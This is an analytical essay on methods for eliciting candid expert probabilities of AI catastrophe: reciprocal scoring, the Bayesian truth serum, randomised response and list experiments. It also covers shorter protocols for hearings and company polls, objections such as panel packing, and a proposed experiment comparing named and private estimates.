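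Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the idea on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast quantities such as oil prices and Covid cases a few weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes by trying to predict the real outcome, another by trying to predict the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random prize draw. The median standardised error (lower is better) was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the control group. Predicting the superforecasters worked about as well as predicting reality, although it did slightly worse on a second measure that used each person's whole range.

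Lehmann objects that the participants were predicting known experts, whose forecasts they probably trusted more than their own. Two equal teams of AI experts would have less reason to trust each other. In a second study, two teams of a dozen accurate forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect Covid deaths, and the teams' results were fairly similar. Nobody can observe what the policies would have done, so the similarity doesn't show that either team was right.

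Reciprocal scoring can also reward conformity directly. In the researchers' model, forecasters care about the truth and about the prize, and the best forecast is a weighted average:

f = (αt + πm)/(α + π)

Here t is what the forecaster believes, m is what they expect the others to say, and α and π are the weights they put on truth and on the prize. In the model, t and m are equal because everyone has equally good, unbiased information, but on AI risk they will often differ. Suppose an expert believes 20% and expects the other team to say 5%. If truth and the prize matter equally to the expert, their best forecast is 12.5%. If the prize matters three times as much, it is 8.75%. The model's argument for larger prizes is that they encourage effort, but here they would move the expert's forecast further from their belief.

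The researchers reply that forecasters will not expect bias from people with strong track records. That helps when the question is about oil prices, but nobody has a track record on AI catastrophes, and each camp already thinks the other is wrong.

Small teams also discourage experts from using private information. Suppose a lab employee knows an alarming test result that each member of the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering. In the researchers' example of a 50-person team, the chance that everyone misses it is only 0.5%. With six people it is 53%, so the employee has good reason to ignore the result, even though it may be the most useful thing anyone on the panel knows.

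Participants could also collude or answer lazily. If they all expect each other to copy the 5% from the AI Impacts survey, copying it is the way to win the prize.

#### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed a way to score answers without simply rewarding agreement. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how many others will choose each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Accurate predictions earn a separate reward. The idea is that people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. If you hold an unusual view, you will probably expect it to be more common than other people do, so answering honestly seems likely to score best.

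Suppose 100 experts say whether they put the chance of catastrophe above 5%, and 40 say yes. Those 40 predicted that 35% would say yes, and the other 60 predicted 20%. The geometric mean of all the predictions is 25%. Each "yes" therefore earns ln(40/25), or 0.47. The corresponding calculation for "no" gives −0.20. "Yes" scores higher because it was more common than the experts predicted.

The Bayesian truth serum needs many respondents and works only for categorical answers. It also assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs and differs only in the evidence they have seen, which is a poor description of people who disagree about how fragile the world is. If everyone else lies, an honest answer may no longer earn the best score.

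Lehmann notes that most experiments on the serum told participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining why. This worked surprisingly well. In one study, people answering hypothetically said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while those who believed that the scoring rewarded honesty said 47%, close to the 44% given by people who really had to donate. But the promise isn't strictly true, because whether honesty earns the most depends on what other people do, and AI researchers are likely to look up the mathematics and find this out.

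Choice-matching, a later variant, would pay experts partly for the accuracy of short-range forecasts made by others who gave the same answer about catastrophe. A sceptic would then do best to give the same answer as other sceptics, provided that sceptics' short-range forecasts differ from everyone else's. Results from the tournament and the collaboration suggest that these forecasts often don't differ.

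Rewarding experts for the reasons they give might be easier. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses a language model to score forecasters' written explanations from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns, one of which is persistence in the face of extreme uncertainty. Experts who knew the list could tailor their explanations to it, so a panel would need to use such scores carefully.

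For now, a panel should probably pay a flat fee for the catastrophe estimates and offer prizes only for the short-range forecasts and for guessing the panel's median in step 3. Experts give that guess separately from their own estimate, so nobody earns anything by changing the estimate they state. In a 2014 experiment that Lehmann describes, people paid according to how their reports compared with others' soon learned to coordinate on false ones, while people paid a fixed amount were more truthful.

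### Asking without finding out who said what

A code number may not reassure someone who fears for their job. Indirect questioning protects people by making any single answer ambiguous. In randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, chance decides whether a person answers the question at all. Suppose a company asks, "Is your probability of an AI catastrophe above 10%?" Each employee secretly rolls a die. Those who roll a one say yes, those who roll a six say no, and the rest answer truthfully. If π is the true share above 10%, the expected share of yes answers is

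λ = 1/6 + (2/3)π

If 36.7% say yes, the estimate of π is (0.367 − 0.167)/0.667, or 30%. The method only partly protects employees. A manager who sees one employee's "yes" can't be sure that the employee's estimate is really above 10%, but the chance that it is has risen from 30% to 68%.

A list experiment hides each employee's answer in a count. Half the employees see four harmless statements and report how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "I put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% agree with the extra statement.

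Both methods add noise, so they need larger samples. The table assumes a true share of 30%, honest answers, and harmless statements whose count has a standard deviation of 1. The margins cover 95% of cases.

| Method | Sample needed for ±10 points | Margin if all 30 members of a team answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 81 | None |
| Die | 201 | ±20 points |
| List | About 1,700 | More than ±70 points |

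A list experiment is useless for a safety team of 30, and the die helps only if a large part of the worried group would hide their worry out of fear. If four of nine worried members hide their worry, a direct poll is 13 points too low, while the die's typical error is about 10 points. People may also refuse to say "yes" when the roll requires it, which makes the estimate wrong. Both methods have long been used to ask about embarrassing or illegal behaviour, but they appear to be untested on AI risk. They also give only the share of people whose probability is above a threshold, so a panel that wanted a median would have to ask about several thresholds.

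Small teams would do better to pool their answers with those of similar teams at other companies, through an outside organisation that publishes only the combined figures.

### Four shorter versions

A host can get most of the protocol's benefit from the order of the questions. Before recording, the host sends the guest a definition of the catastrophe and a date, and asks for a probability in writing. On air, the host asks for that probability before quoting anyone else's, then asks what it would be if the guest ignored other people's opinions. The host mentions another person's estimate only after that, and asks whether it changes the guest's answer. These steps take about two minutes, but they don't reduce the audience's influence on what the guest says.

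For a legislative hearing, the committee's staff send every witness the same two questions a week ahead, one assuming the bill passes and one assuming it doesn't. Witnesses return sealed answers and say whether they speak for themselves or their employer. The chair publishes all the answers at once when the hearing opens, so nobody answers first. Company witnesses will clear their answers with lawyers, so the committee should treat those answers as company statements.

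A company's internal poll should ask each employee for their own estimate and their guess at the company's median, because the gap between the two can reveal worries that employees wrongly believe are rare. An outside firm should collect the answers and report no results for groups smaller than about ten people. Repeated polls need extra care because, if a team's average changes just after one person leaves, colleagues may be able to work out what that person said.

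A government advisory panel has the time and money for all eight steps. It should also answer some test questions with known answers. Its report should give officials the estimates with and without each policy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock worry that people who see a threat as imminent will overstate it on purpose, and they want caution applied only after officials have received the forecasts.

### Objections

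Anonymity makes it impossible to hold anyone accountable for a reckless estimate. The panel can keep some accountability by publishing its members' names and requiring each member to defend their reasons to colleagues who disagree. It could also reveal who gave each estimate after some years, but American central bankers became less willing to dissent even with a five-year delay. The public's right to know probably outweighs the gain in candour from anonymity for decision-makers such as ministers, but probably not for advisers.

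Packing the panel is harder to prevent. If ten members of a 20-person panel say 20% and ten say 0.2%, the log-odds average is 2.2%. Whoever appoints the panel could raise that to 5.6% by replacing four sceptics with four worried experts, or lower it to 0.8% by doing the reverse. Sealed envelopes don't prevent this. The organisers could define the pool of eligible experts in advance, draw members by lot and publish how many declined, but someone still has to decide who counts as an expert on AI catastrophe, and that choice may affect the result more than anything in the eight steps.

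Any published result also becomes an anchor for the next panel. Keeping the result secret would make the exercise pointless, and if the median were left out, journalists would calculate it. The next panel's organizers can at least ask members which earlier figures they remember, and include some newcomers who haven't followed the subject. These steps would show how far the old figure had spread, though they wouldn't restore the members' independence.

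The most serious worry is that a careful procedure makes guesses look like measurements. People who work on forecasting partly share this worry. In a forum discussion, *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, one supporter of forecasting research concedes that it "still has a ton of flaws" and says it is still hard to identify accurate forecasters on AI and to fit conditional forecasts to what decision-makers need. Lehmann also advises against using the reward schemes in policy yet.

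The protocol cannot give experts knowledge they lack. If a third of the members tick the box for "no meaningful number", every report of the median should include that fraction. The procedure can support claims about what these experts believe and how much they disagree. Some officials will misuse the result by quoting it as the chance of catastrophe.

### The missing experiment

An experiment that compares AI experts' named and private answers could also test the effect of seeing colleagues' answers, if it included a third condition. The organisers would recruit 240 AI experts who have never published an estimate, including employees of AI companies, academics and known sceptics. All of them would answer the same question in a sealed form. A month later the organisers would randomly assign them to three conditions and ask again, without showing them their earlier answers:

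- Sealed: the second estimate stays private, as the first did.
- Anonymous feedback: experts in groups of ten see one another's unsigned first estimates, then answer privately.
- Named and public: experts learn before answering that their second estimates will appear under their names on a public website. They see no one else's estimate first.

Every expert must agree beforehand to any of the three conditions, including publication. This will put off the most cautious experts, so the experiment will probably understate how much an audience affects the answers.

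The main outcome is the second estimate in log-odds, adjusted for the first. Suppose that the experts' log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, which means that about two thirds of a panel centred on 5% would lie between 0.7% and 28%. If the first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment leaves a standard deviation of 1.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (0.693 in log-odds), while comparing two conditions with the sealed one, each condition needs

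n = 2 × (2.24 + 0.84)² × 1.2²/0.693² ≈ 57

Experts who see the same feedback will tend to shift their probabilities in similar ways. If group membership explains 5% of the variation, the number of experts needed rises to about 70 per condition, and recruiting 80 leaves some room for dropouts. Detecting a change of half that size or less would take many more people. Detecting a 1.5-fold change in the odds would take about 170 per condition before adjusting for group membership.

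The second outcome is the spread of the estimates. With 80 people per condition, the experiment could detect a fall of roughly 30% in the standard deviation, so it would easily detect if feedback halved the spread.

| Result, compared with the sealed condition | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Named estimates are lower | Experts soften their numbers in public |
| Named estimates are higher | Experts exaggerate in public, as critics of the industry suspect |
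| Named estimates have the same average but less spread | Experts move towards a figure they think is acceptable |
| Named estimates have the same average but more spread | Experts try to stand out, or different audiences pull them in opposite directions |
| Feedback narrows the spread | Experts learn from one another's numbers or conform to them |
| No clear difference | A doubling of the odds is unlikely, but smaller effects remain possible |

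The organisers should decide in advance to analyse company employees and academics separately, because if employees raise their estimates and academics lower theirs, the changes could cancel out in the average.

A month after publication, everyone would give one more sealed estimate. If the named experts return to their first answers, their public estimates had changed but their beliefs had not. If they repeat their public figure, they may have come to believe it, or they may just want to be consistent with their published answer.
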